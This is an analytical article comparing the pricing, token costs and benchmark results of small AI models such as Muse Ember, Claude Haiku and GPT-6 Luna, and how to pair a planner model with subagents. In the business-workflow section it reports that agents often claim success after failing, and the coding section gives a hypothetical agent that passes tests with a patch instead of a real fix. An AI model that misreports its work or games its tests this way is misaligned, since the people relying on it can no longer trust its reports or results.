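The Haiku prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Luna's basic prices come from Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026), and its higher prices for long prompts come from Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). Luna's cached input price is an inference from Artificial Analysis, which found that Ember 1.0's cached input, at $0.004, was 60% cheaper than Haiku's and Luna's. The DeepSeek prices come from DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* and are consistent with the yuan prices that TechNode (2026) reported DeepSeek had sent its customers. The GLM prices come from Adi's *GLM-5.3-Flash pricing* (2026), which took them from Z.ai's documentation.

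DeepSeek charges peak prices on weekdays from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. These hours fall outside office hours in New York but cover most of the morning in Berlin.

For work that can wait, Haiku may be cheaper than Ember. Anthropic's Batch API takes a large set of requests, returns the results later and charges half price. Sorting the online shop's 10,000 emails would cost $2.00 on Haiku at the normal price, $1.00 on Haiku as a batch and $1.40 on Ember 1.1. Ember's published prices include no batch rate. Batches don't suit most agents, though, because an agent needs the result of one call before it can make the next.

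The email comparison assumes that the same text comes to the same number of tokens on both models, which may be wrong. Each company has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. According to Anthropic, the same text comes to about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5, and Willison measured about 25% more on one long prompt. If the emails came to 40% more tokens on Haiku than on Ember, the batch would cost the same on both. A developer can check by sending a few of the same emails to both models and comparing the token counts in the replies.

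### The price cuts of 2026

Small models were far more expensive in the summer of 2026. The table shows the main cuts, with DeepSeek's off-peak prices.

| Date | Model | New input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 to $0.20 | $6.00 to $1.20 |
| September 10 | DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash | $0.22 to $0.15 | $0.66 to $0.60 |
| September 22 | GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 to $0.10 | $1.20 to $0.50 |
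| October 7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 | $1.00 to $0.10 | $5.00 to $0.50 |
| December 8 | Muse Ember 1.0 to 1.1 | $0.10 to $0.07 | $0.50 to $0.35 |

Luna's July starting prices follow from the 80% cut that *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) describes Haiku's October price cut, but the new tokenizer reduces the saving on the same text from 90% to about 87%.

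Prices fell partly because the models became cheaper to run. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited improvements in caching and inference (running a trained model). According to DeepSeek (2026), V4.1 Flash stores a prompt using a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation and an eighth as much disk space. This helps most with agents, and DeepSeek accordingly made its largest cut to the price of cached input, which fell by 57%, as *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* calculates.

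Anthropic and then Meta probably matched OpenAI's price, since lower running costs can't explain why three companies with different models and hardware all arrived at $0.10 and $0.50. Meta had already presented itself as the cheap alternative in July, when Mark Zuckerberg complained of other labs' "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidize its models with advertising revenue, which companies that depend on API sales and subscriptions can't do. Nobody outside Meta knows whether it does this with Ember.

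Prices have also gone up. DeepSeek's September cut came a month after an increase, according to TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. APIYI (2026) reports that Z.ai sold GLM-5.3-Flash at half price until September 9, so its price then doubled. Because prices change this often, it's worth making the model easy to replace in the harness and keeping a set of test jobs to run on the next candidate.

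### The same agent job on each model

If every model used the same number of tokens, 1,000 of the 40-call jobs from the previous section would cost:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Ember 1.1 | $5.50 | $3.78 | $7.00 | $16.28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $11.78 | $5.67 | $12.00 | $29.45 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $7.85 | $18.92 | $10.00 | $36.77 |
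| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $9.81 | $18.92 | $10.00 | $38.73 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $23.55 | $11.35 | $24.00 | $58.90 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $11.78 | $56.75 | $10.00 | $78.52 |

GLM has the same output price as Haiku but costs twice as much for this job because its cached input costs three times as much. Ember 1.0 would have cost $25.42, about a third less than Haiku and Luna, despite having the same headline prices.

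Haiku costs slightly more than Luna because Anthropic charges extra to store text in the cache. Storing text for five minutes costs $0.125 per million tokens instead of the usual $0.10, and storing it for an hour costs $0.20. The table uses the five-minute price. An agent that often waits ten minutes for a test run would need the one-hour option, which raises Haiku's total to $44.62.

Haiku's price for long prompts matters much more. If the job grows to 80 calls, the input passes 100,000 tokens on the 55th call, and from then on every token costs five times as much, including cached ones. The price per call rises from $0.0014 on the 54th call to $0.0072 on the 55th. The whole job costs about $0.27 on Haiku, $0.096 on Luna and $0.036 on Ember 1.1.

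Splitting a long job in two saves almost nothing on Ember, but on Haiku two 40-call jobs would together cost $0.077, less than a third of the price of one 80-call job. A harness for Haiku should therefore shorten the history, or hand work to subagents, before the prompt reaches 100,000 tokens.

### Why cost per task gives a different ranking

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. One may reason at length before each step, or need ten attempts at something another gets right in two. In November, Artificial Analysis measured the average cost per task by running the models on its Intelligence Index. Ember 1.0 cost $0.14 and Haiku $0.41, and both scored 36. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.60 and scored 33, while GLM cost $0.58 and scored 28.

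Applying each rival's prices to the tokens that Ember 1.0 used separates the effect of prices from that of token use. The previous section split Ember's cost per task into $0.042 for output and $0.094 for input. The calculation below assumes that cached tokens made up 70% of the input cost, or about half of the total cost per task. That share is plausible because cached tokens make up most of the cost in Artificial Analysis's agent tests, and the index also includes tests without tools. The calculation ignores the higher prices for long prompts.

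| Model | Score | Measured cost per task | Ember 1.0's tokens at this model's prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Ember 1.0 | 36 | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | $0.15 | $0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 | $0.24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28 | $0.58 | $0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 33 | $0.60 | $0.14 |

For GLM, the price of cached input could explain the entire gap. GLM's cached input costs 7.5 times as much as Ember 1.0's, which would have brought the bill to about $0.58 even if GLM had used as many tokens as Ember. This figure assumes a 70% share of cached input. It would be $0.52 with a 60% share and $0.63 with an 80% share, while the other figures in the column would change by less than two cents.

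DeepSeek cost more than Ember in the test because it used more tokens. Ember's tokens would have cost about the same at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, so DeepSeek must have used about four times as many. If Artificial Analysis calculated with peak prices, DeepSeek used about twice as many. The test used DeepSeek's October 17 version, which already produced shorter outputs than the September version, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that hosts AI models.

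Both causes apply to Haiku. Artificial Analysis found that Ember used roughly a third as many output tokens as Haiku, so Haiku's output would have cost about $0.13 instead of $0.04. Haiku's higher cached price adds about $0.10. The remaining $0.09 or so of the measured cost could come from additional input or from prompts above 100,000 tokens. Luna probably used about a third fewer tokens than Ember, which offset most of its higher cached price, but it scored much lower.

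An old cost per task can mislead as badly as a list price, because costs and scores are comparable only within one version of the index. Z.ai's *Model Overview* advertises a score of 57 for GLM at $0.045 per task. Both figures come from an earlier version of the index, and the cost reflects the discounted token price. Doubling the cost to undo the discount gives $0.09, less than a sixth of the November cost, so the tasks in the later version must have taken many more tokens.

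These results matter most for long jobs at high effort. When a model sorts email at low effort, its reply has to be short and it has little room to waste tokens, so the price list is a fairly good guide to the actual cost.

### Meta's claim of more intelligence per dollar

In November, Meta announced that Ember offers "more intelligence per dollar" than Haiku or Luna "at any reasoning setting". The announcement includes a table of scores and costs from Artificial Analysis, so anyone can test the claim by dividing each score by its cost. The last column shows which settings are on the efficiency frontier, meaning no other setting in the table scores at least as high at a lower cost.

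| Model and reasoning effort | Cost per task | Score | Points per dollar | On the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna, high | $0.073 | 21.4 | 293 | Yes |
| Haiku, medium | $0.092 | 24.6 | 267 | Yes |
| Luna, xhigh | $0.104 | 23.3 | 224 | No |
| Ember 1.0, xhigh | $0.116 | 33.9 | 292 | Yes |
| Ember 1.0, max | $0.136 | 35.8 | 263 | Yes |
| Luna, max | $0.152 | 27.8 | 183 | No |
| Haiku, high | $0.159 | 29.6 | 186 | No |
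| Haiku, xhigh | $0.248 | 34.3 | 138 | No |
| Haiku, max | $0.411 | 36.2 | 88 | Yes |

Taken literally, the claim is false. Haiku at medium effort gets 267 points per dollar, compared with 263 for Ember at max. Luna at high effort also gets more points per dollar than Ember at either max or xhigh, though its lead over xhigh is too small to be meaningful. Using the score of 34.2 given earlier for Ember at xhigh, which is 0.3 points higher than the one in this table, would raise Ember's ratio to 295, above Luna's.

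The claim holds between settings of the same name, which may be what Meta meant. At xhigh, Ember gets 292 points per dollar, Luna 224 and Haiku 138, and the order is the same at max. But Anthropic's "xhigh" doesn't necessarily involve as much reasoning as Meta's. The table also has no results for Ember below xhigh, so it can't support a claim about "any" setting.

Points per dollar is a poor way to choose a model because cheap models that fail often can still rank high. A model that scored 5 at $0.01 per task would get 500 points per dollar, more than any model in the table, but would be useless for most of the work. Buyers usually want either the lowest price for the quality they need or the best model within a fixed budget.

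Luna at max effort isn't on the efficiency frontier, because Ember at max scores eight points more for less money. Haiku at high and xhigh aren't on it for the same reason. Haiku at max is on the frontier because it scores 0.4 points more than Ember, but it costs three times as much. Few buyers would pay that for a difference that disappears when both scores are rounded to 36. The other rival settings all cost less than Ember at xhigh and score at least nine points lower, so they would make sense only for someone with easy tasks or a budget below $0.116 per task.

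Meta's other claim, that Ember was on the frontier of the full Artificial Analysis leaderboard, is therefore stronger. Artificial Analysis confirmed it for both xhigh and max.

Version 1.1 scored 41 at $0.077 per task. That is about 530 points per dollar, now more than any setting in the November table. Eight of the nine settings cost more and score lower. The ninth, Luna at high effort, is still cheaper by less than half a cent per task, but it scores about half as much.

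The closest rival at this level is a larger model. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol also scored 41 at low effort, for $0.18 per task. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in September. If GPT-6.2 Sol has the same price, it costs about 29 times as much per token as Ember 1.1 but only a little over twice as much per task. At $10 per million, $0.18 would pay for at most 18,000 output tokens, while Ember averaged 96,000. Developers comparing Ember with a stronger model therefore have reason to include that model's low-effort settings.

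### Open weights and data terms

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash have open weights under the permissive MIT license. This rarely makes them cheaper than Ember, but it gives customers more control.

DeepSeek has 552 billion parameters, which take up 552 GB at one byte each. It uses only 8 billion of them for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, but all of them have to be available. Yotta Labs puts the practical minimum for running it at a server with eight graphics processors. If such a server rented for $20 an hour, it would have to finish more than 1,200 of the 40-call jobs every hour to cost less per job than Ember 1.1.

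GLM is smaller, with 320 billion parameters. In *GLM-5.3-Flash FP8 running on 2×L40S (sm_89) + EPYC 9845*, a user describes running it offline on a server with two graphics cards and 768 GB of memory. A law firm that isn't allowed to send client files to anyone else could consider a machine like this even if each job cost more.

Most customers would use a hosting company instead. Cloudflare offers GLM at the same price as Z.ai, so a customer can avoid sending data to Z.ai without paying extra. Open weights also protect customers against changes by the developer. In September, DeepSeek began sending all requests for its larger V4 Pro model to V4.1 Flash. Anyone whose prompts worked better on V4 Pro could move to Yotta Labs, which still hosted it. Meta replaced Ember 1.0 after four weeks, and no other company can keep it running because its weights are closed. Haiku's weights are also closed,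 but Anthropic has committed to keeping version 5.5 available until at least October 7, 2027.

Data terms can affect the price directly. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, customers who want their requests processed only in the United States pay 10% more. Meta has gone the other way and offered a large discount to customers who let it use their data. Meta's developer page for Spark 1.3 listed two versions of the model in September:

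| Version | New input | Cached input | Output | Customer data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| muse-spark-1.3 | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 | Not used to improve Meta's products |
| muse-spark-1.3-contributor | $0.10 | $0.002 | $0.20 | Used to improve Meta's products |

The 40-call job would cost $0.47 on the standard version and $0.016 on the contributor version. Meta in effect paid $0.45 per job for the data through a 97% discount.

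Ember may not have a contributor version. Artificial Analysis lists one set of prices for each version of Ember, and the September page predates the model. The model list in the API will show whether the Spark offer still exists and whether Meta has added an Ember identifier ending in "-contributor".

Ember 1.1 leaves little reason to accept the Spark offer. At Ember's standard price, the 40-call job costs less than a tenth of a cent more than on the contributor version of Spark 1.3, and Ember scores higher, 41 against 37. Under the Spark offer, an agent working on the shop's website would also send Meta the shop's source code, and one sorting its email would send customers' names and complaints. The shop might accept that for product descriptions already public, but it would save only about 65 cents per 1,000 jobs.

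## What the tests show it does well and badly

Ember 1.1 beats Claude Haiku 5.5 at using business software, working in a terminal and answering questions about long documents. Haiku is better at recalling facts and at writing code that a project's maintainers would accept. The table gives the latest scores for both versions of Ember and for Haiku, all at max effort. Every row is a percentage except the Coding Agent Index, which is a composite score. Higher is better in every row but the last.

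| Test | Ember 1.0 | Ember 1.1 | Haiku 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 37.8 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 (terminal work) | 41.9 | 54.0 | 33.3 |
| FrontierCode 2.0.1 (code changes) | 27.0 | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| Coding Agent Index 2.1 | 40 | 46 | 30 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 22.8 | 27.4 | 20.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use), whole tasks | 33.8 | 39.1 | 27.8 |
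| AA-Omniscience (knowledge), correct answers | 21.1 | 25.0 | 34.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 17.4 | 24.2 | about 35 |

The knowledge scores come from Artificial Analysis and the others from Meta, which took several of them from Artificial Analysis.

### What the Intelligence Index contains

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, two weeks before Ember came out. The index is a weighted average of nine tests:

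| Test | Weight | Tasks | What the model must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | Produce documents for long business projects |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | Carry out workflows across business apps |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | Answer a question about a long PDF |
| FrontierCode | 15% | 132 | Change the code of real open-source projects |
| Terminal-Bench | 10% | 66 | Complete technical jobs in a terminal |
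| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | Carry out scientific research in a terminal |
| CritPt | 10% | 40 | Solve research-level physics problems |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | Answer factual questions from memory |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | Answer very hard expert questions |

Tests with private tasks or answers account for 60% of the weight, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions. Artificial Analysis runs most of the smaller tests three or five times to reduce the effect of luck. It runs every model in its own harness, Stirrup, for some of the agent tests.

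Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October, 58 at max effort. At low effort it scored 35, below Ember 1.1's 41.

The total score is a poor guide to how a model will do at a particular job. Ember 1.0 and Haiku both scored 36 in November, but they did well on different tests. With each gap multiplied by its weight in the index, Ember gained 0.8 points over Haiku on Terminal-Bench and 0.9 for hallucinating less. It lost 1.2 on FrontierCode and 1.4 for answering fewer questions correctly in AA-Omniscience.

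The same method shows where version 1.1 improved. Its index score rose by 4.7 points, of which Terminal-Bench accounts for 1.2, FrontierCode 0.4, GDP.pdf 0.2 and AA-Omniscience almost nothing. The other 2.8 points came from the remaining five tests. One of these, AutomationBench-AA, has a weight of only 5%, so most of the 2.8 points probably came from the tests of long office projects, science and expert questions. Any improvement in science is of little use to someone who wants a model to open files and run tests.

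Small differences between published index scores often come from updates to the index. Haiku scored 36.2 in November and 36.5 in December, when Meta used version 5.0.2 of the index. The model hadn't changed, but its rounded score is 36 in one of Meta's tables and 37 in the other.

### Business workflows

In AutomationBench, an agent works alone in a small simulated company with its own customer records, inboxes and spreadsheets. Zapier, which developed the test, gives an example in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. The agent receives a message that a deal with Meridian Corp has closed, and it has to record this and notify the right team.

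The records contain three deals with nearly the same name. One spreadsheet has two exchange rates, and the agent must use the newer one to convert €120,000 into $156,000. Another lists an outdated tier for the customer, and the tier determines which team to notify. The rule for choosing the team is in an email that the message doesn't mention. The customer's parent company also has an open support case, so the agent must notify a second team.

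A program then checks six facts about the simulated company, without relying on the agent's own account of its work. The right deal must have the status "Closed Won", the executive and support teams must each have received an email with the correct details, and three other teams must not have received one.

Zapier gives credit for a task only if every check passes. Artificial Analysis scores the same tasks by separating objectives, which the agent must achieve, from guardrails, which are rules it must not break (*Announcing AutomationBench-AA*, 2026). The agent's score on each task is the share of objectives it achieved, or zero if it broke a guardrail.

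An agent that handles the Meridian deal correctly but misses the support case achieves two of three objectives, so Artificial Analysis gives it 67% and Zapier gives it zero. An agent that emails every team achieves all three objectives, but both give it zero because it should not have emailed three of those teams.

This is probably why Meta gives Ember 1.0 a score of 37.8 while Artificial Analysis gives it 68.1%. Meta's table labels the test "AutomationBench-AA" without naming the measure, but 37.8 is plausible as a score under Zapier's rule. Other models also score lower under that rule. For example, Gemini 4 Neon leads Artificial Analysis's *AutomationBench-AA* ranking with 79.3%, but scores between 59% and 68% in the four of Zapier's six departments where it leads.

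If Meta did use Zapier's rule, Ember 1.0 completed 37.8% of the tasks and earned about half credit, on average, for the rest. The 37.8% figure is the better one for planning, because someone still has to find and fix a half-finished task. Meta reports that version 1.1 completes 42.2%, about three times as many as Haiku and twice as many as GPT-6 Luna. Artificial Analysis's measure put even version 1.0 level with the much larger Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra.

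Ember's lead may not carry over to very different workflows. The scored tasks are private, but Zapier has published 600 others and describes how developers can use them for reinforcement learning. Training on the public tasks would help a model with the private ones, and nobody outside Meta knows whether Ember was trained on them.

Results also vary by type of work. On Zapier's leaderboard, the best model completes 68% of marketing tasks but only 46% of support tasks and 43% of HR tasks. A company that uses Ember to automate HR may well get results below Ember's average.

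Agents also tend to report success when they have failed. In one analysis that Zapier describes, an Opus model did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. Some agents processed part of a list and then summarized the job as if they had finished it. The analysis didn't include Ember, but developers shouldn't assume that Ember is any different.

### Coding

The 66 jobs in Terminal-Bench range from software and machine learning to security and hardware. The agent works by typing commands, and automated tests check the result. Ember 1.1 passes 54.0% of the jobs and Haiku 33.3%, a gap equivalent to about 14 jobs.

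The two models look much closer in Meta's table from November, which lists Ember 1.0 at 40.9 and Haiku at 39.2. Artificial Analysis gives Haiku 32.8. Meta labeled the row "best published harness", so the 39.2 probably comes from a run in another harness, perhaps Claude Code. This would fit Meta's earlier practice, since its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes using rivals' self-reported scores on coding and agent tests.

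Both figures can be correct, because a harness affects which tools a model has and how much of its history it receives. The 32.8 is the better guide for someone who plans to run both models in the same custom harness. The 39.2, which is only about one job behind Ember 1.0, is more useful to someone who would run Haiku in the harness that suits it best. In December, Meta switched to Artificial Analysis's results for Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 jobs with updated checks.

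FrontierCode is the only test in Meta's December table on which Ember 1.1 scores lower than Haiku. The agent has to make a change to a real open-source project that a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, would merge. Automated tests and a language model assess each change, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. Haiku scores 34.9, Ember 1.1 29.7 and Ember 1.0 27.0. The best model in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 46%.

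Ember may be better at writing code that works than code a maintainer would accept. In the tax bug from the first section, an agent could stop the double charge by dividing the tax by two whenever the customer enters a discount code. The shop's tests would pass, but a maintainer would reject the change because it leaves the faulty function in place. However, the two tests of Ember contain different kinds of work, so this is only one possible explanation for the results.

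The Coding Agent Index measures a model together with a harness. Artificial Analysis runs Ember in Muse Code, Haiku in Claude Code and Luna in OpenAI's Codex. In November, Ember 1.0 led with 46 points. Its advantage came from Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA, in which the agent answers questions about a codebase. It trailed Haiku on FrontierCode here too.

In December, Ember 1.0 had only 40 points on version 2.1 of the same index:

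| | November | December, version 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ember 1.0 | 46 | 40 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 37 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 26 |
| Ember 1.1 | | 46 |
| Muse Wonder | | 44 |

All three older scores fell by five to seven points, so the index became harder; Ember 1.0 didn't get worse. In its December announcement, Artificial Analysis didn't explain what changed. The updates to Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode probably didn't cause the drop, since they changed Ember's and Haiku's scores on those tests by at most one point. A change to the questions about code, or to the index's weights, could have had a larger effect.

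Ember 1.0 scored 46 points in November and version 1.1 scores 46 now, but the index changed in between. On the same index, version 1.1 scores six points higher than 1.0. It also scores slightly higher than Muse Wonder. These results are for Ember in Muse Code, and its score could differ in another harness, as Haiku's two Terminal-Bench results suggest.

### Long documents and office projects

GDP.pdf is a Surge AI test with 100 questions about 4,592 pages of professional documents from ten fields (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The model gets no tools. Each question has a list of criteria, and an answer that misses any of them fails.

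Ember 1.1 has a pass rate of 27.4%, compared with 22.8% for both Ember 1.0 and Luna and 20.8% for Haiku. This is close to the best result in October, Muse Wonder Full's 33%.

Ember may get most individual facts right despite these scores, because an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. A model that met each of ten criteria 88% of the time, independently, would meet all ten only 28% of the time (0.88^10). Ember could therefore be quite reliable at finding one renewal date and still fail most requests for a complete review of a contract. A developer can ask for a few facts at a time instead, since caching keeps the repeated input cheap.

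AA-Briefcase is closer to the work of a consultant or analyst. The model takes on projects that would last several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of source files, and has to produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Graders check whether each piece meets the requirements and compare different models' work in pairs.

The comparisons give each model an Elo rating, a type of score from chess. On the usual scale, a model rated d points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. Ember 1.0 has 1,521 points and Haiku 1,574, so Ember should win about 42% of their comparisons. Against Claude Sonnet 5.5, which led in October with 1,812, it should win about 16%.

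Haiku is modestly better than Ember at this kind of work, but the best models are far better. Ember is therefore poorly suited to making client presentations, even when it has read the source documents correctly.

### Computer use

In OSWorld, an agent uses desktop applications on a real operating system. The tasks are long. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* estimates that a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for one, and each has an average of 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that the agent reaches. The binary score counts only tasks in which it reaches all of them. Meta reports results for version 2.1, which probably works the same way:

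| | Partial score | Binary score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ember 1.1 | 75.7 | 39.1 |
| Ember 1.0 | 69.5 | 33.8 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 68.9 | 27.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50.5 | 17.0 |

Ember 1.0 and Haiku got about equally far through the tasks on average, but Ember completed more of them in full. Ember 1.1 leaves 61% of the tasks unfinished, and on those it reaches about 60% of the checkpoints. An agent that stops partway through a task in a company's real software may leave an invoice with the right customer but the wrong amount.

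The evidence for Haiku is stronger on short office tasks in a browser. Artificial Analysis tested agents on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which the agents saw only as screenshots. Haiku was one of five models that lost no points to mistakes in operating the browser. The agents lost points mostly by misreading values on the screen, and their reports usually didn't reveal these errors.

Ember may be good at reading small details in images. In November, Meta reported that version 1.0 scored 80.6 on PerceptionBench, a test of fine visual perception with tools, compared with 78.6 for Haiku and 62.8 for Luna. The test doesn't measure whether a model that reads a value correctly can then enter it in the right cell.

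### Knowledge

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions from economically important fields. The model can't search for information, but it can decline to answer. Ember 1.0 answered 21.1% correctly, the lowest share among the models of similar intelligence that Artificial Analysis compared. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 50.5%.

Ember 1.0 had a hallucination rate of 17.4%, half of Haiku's, because it declined 64% of the questions. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Ember 1.0 failed to answer 78.9% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to 13.7% of all questions.

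The other published figures fit this definition. The 21.1% correct, 13.7% wrong and 64% declined add up to 98.8%, and rounding or partly correct answers could account for the rest. The total would be 102.5% if the rate were a share of all questions, and only about 91% if it were a share of the questions Ember attempted.

The definition makes it possible to calculate how often each model gives a wrong answer:

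| | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Correct share of correct and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ember 1.0 | 21.1% | 13.7% | 65.2% | 61% |
| Ember 1.1 | 25.0% | 18.2% | 56.9% | 58% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 34.7% | about 23% | about 43% | about 60% |

The last column shows that Ember and Haiku are both right about 60% of the time when they answer. Ember's hallucination rate is low because it answers less often, so its answers are no more trustworthy than Haiku's.

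Version 1.1 attempts more questions than version 1.0. Out of 3,000 questions, it gave about 117 more correct answers and about 133 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point, version 1.1 scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.9 points. For a shop that tells customers which lamps are safe in a bathroom, the penalty should be far higher. A developer who relied on version 1.0 to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly should test this again with version 1.1.

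Small models generally know less because they have fewer parameters to store facts in. Putting the facts in the prompt can compensate for this. If the shop includes the lamp's manual with the customer's question, Ember has to find the answer in a document, which it does fairly well. A web search can also help.

### Other tests in Meta's tables

In Meta's December table, Ember 1.1 ranks first on 11 of 12 tests, all except FrontierCode. The table leaves out AA-Omniscience and AA-Briefcase, two tests on which Haiku beat Ember 1.0.

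The table adds results from Arena, best known for ranking models by users' votes, and from the evaluation company Vals AI:

| Test | Ember 1.1 | Ember 1.0 | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vals Index | 61.7 | 58.1 | 57.0 | 50.3 |
| Agent Arena Index | 1,125 | 1,098 | 1,103 | 1,100 |
| Arena-3D | 1,690 | 1,577 | 1,630 | 1,586 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 66.4 | 61.6 | 57.0 | 57.1 |
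| Personal Superintelligence Index | 50.6 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 37.8 |

The Vals Index, which comes from a different company, ranks the four models in nearly the same order as the Intelligence Index. Version 1.0 came last on both Arena tests, though by only a few points on Agent Arena. Neither Arena test was in Meta's November table. Meta may have left them out because of the low scores, or the results may not have existed yet. Haiku ran at high effort on both Arena tests and might have done better at max effort.

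The Personal Superintelligence Index deserves the least weight. Meta describes it as an internal composite of personal and knowledge work, so outsiders can't check the tasks or the grading. Ember 1.0 had one of its largest leads over Haiku on this test.

### Which jobs suit Ember

The results support using Ember 1.1 for these jobs:

- Updating records and sending messages across business apps, if a program or a person checks the final state. Ember is far ahead of Haiku here but still fails more than half of AutomationBench's tasks.
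- Running tests, fixing builds and doing other terminal work in which a test can tell whether the job succeeded.
- Finding out how existing code works, such as which functions compute tax.
- Extracting a few specific facts from a long document included in the prompt.
- Filling in forms in desktop software, if someone looks at the result before it takes effect.

Haiku or a stronger model is a better choice for these:

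- Answering factual questions from memory, especially about health, law or safety.
- Writing code that will go into a project without review.
- Producing a finished report or presentation from a large set of files.
- Reviewing a whole contract in one pass, when missing a single clause would be expensive. Even the best models fail most questions of this kind in GDP.pdf, so a person should check their work too.

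These tests don't measure some of the jobs that Meta recommends Ember for. None of the tests covers sorting an email into one of four queues, or any other quick decision at low effort. The Intelligence Index is also mainly English text, so it doesn't show how well Ember handles a complaint in Polish or a recorded phone call. For such jobs, developers will learn more from a trial on their own examples than from any score in the tables.

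## Dividing work between a planner and Muse Ember

Deutscher reports that Meta recommends pairing Ember with a stronger planner, which costs less than having the stronger model do everything. Developers can also combine a cheap model and a strong one through a router, which picks one of them for each request, or a cascade, which sends every request to the cheap model first and uses the strong model only if the result fails a check.

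Muse Wonder is the obvious planner within Meta's range. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a listing on the price-comparison site ModelIndex, gives the model's October prices per million tokens as $4 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output. New input and output each cost 57 times as much as on Ember 1.1, and cached input costs 100 times as much.

### From the plan to the merged result

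Suppose the online shop uses both models to add the returns form from the 40-call job. The harness first sends Wonder the shop owner's request, a list of the website's files and the contents of the few that matter most. Wonder splits the work into four subtasks: storing a return in the database, building the page with the form, sending the customer a confirmation email, and testing that these three parts work together.

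A job is best divided into parts that depend little on each other. The page and the email only have to use the same few names, such as order_number and reason, so separate agents can build them. Two agents working on the same database function would each have to keep track of almost everything the other did. Wonder has to set the shared names in the plan, or one agent may store a "reason" while another looks for a "return_reason".

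Only the shop owner can answer some questions, such as whether customers abroad may use the form. Meta describes Wonder as asking for clarification when needed. Asking at this stage wastes much less work than asking after four subagents have built the wrong thing.

Wonder then writes a brief for each subagent, which starts out knowing nothing about the job. A brief for a search can be very short. The software company Coder gives an example for its own agent tool with the title "Find the callsites" and the instruction "Locate where X is computed and report back". A subagent that edits code needs more:

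```
Task: Add a function save_return(order_number, reason) to returns.py.
Allowed reasons: damaged, wrong item, changed mind.
Refuse orders delivered more than 30 days ago.
Change only returns.py and test_returns.py.
Done when: all tests in test_returns.py pass.
Report: files changed, test results, anything you had to assume.
Use at most 150 words.
```

The limit on files keeps two agents from editing the same one. The "done when" line lets Ember continue until the tests pass instead of stopping when the code looks finished. The brief can't cover everything, so it includes a request for Ember's assumptions, which show Wonder how Ember filled the gaps.

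The harness can enforce some of these limits. Coder's example security audit agent has instructions not to make changes, and its configuration also removes its editing tools and its ability to start more subagents. Removing the editing tools prevents the agent from using them to change files, even if it misreads its instructions.

The harness also has to decide what to send with the brief. On Ember, 20,000 tokens of files add only $0.0014 to the first call, so the better reason to leave files out is that outdated or irrelevant ones might mislead the model. The owner's original request is worth including word for word, because the subagent can then find details that Wonder's brief omits, such as that customers abroad pay their own postage.

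Once the plan specifies the shared names, the agents for the database, page and email can work in parallel, but testing the whole form has to wait until they finish. If each call takes five seconds, a single agent needs 200 seconds for its 40 calls. Three subagents making ten calls each in parallel, followed by a fourth making ten calls for the tests, need 100 seconds plus the time for planning and merging.

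Agents working in the same folder can overwrite each other's changes. Meta's developer page for Spark 1.3 links to a guide for giving each subagent its own worktree, a separate working copy of the code. This prevents overwriting, but the subagents' changes can still be incompatible. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Meta trained Spark 1.1 both to delegate work and to receive it, so Wonder and Ember have probably had similar training.

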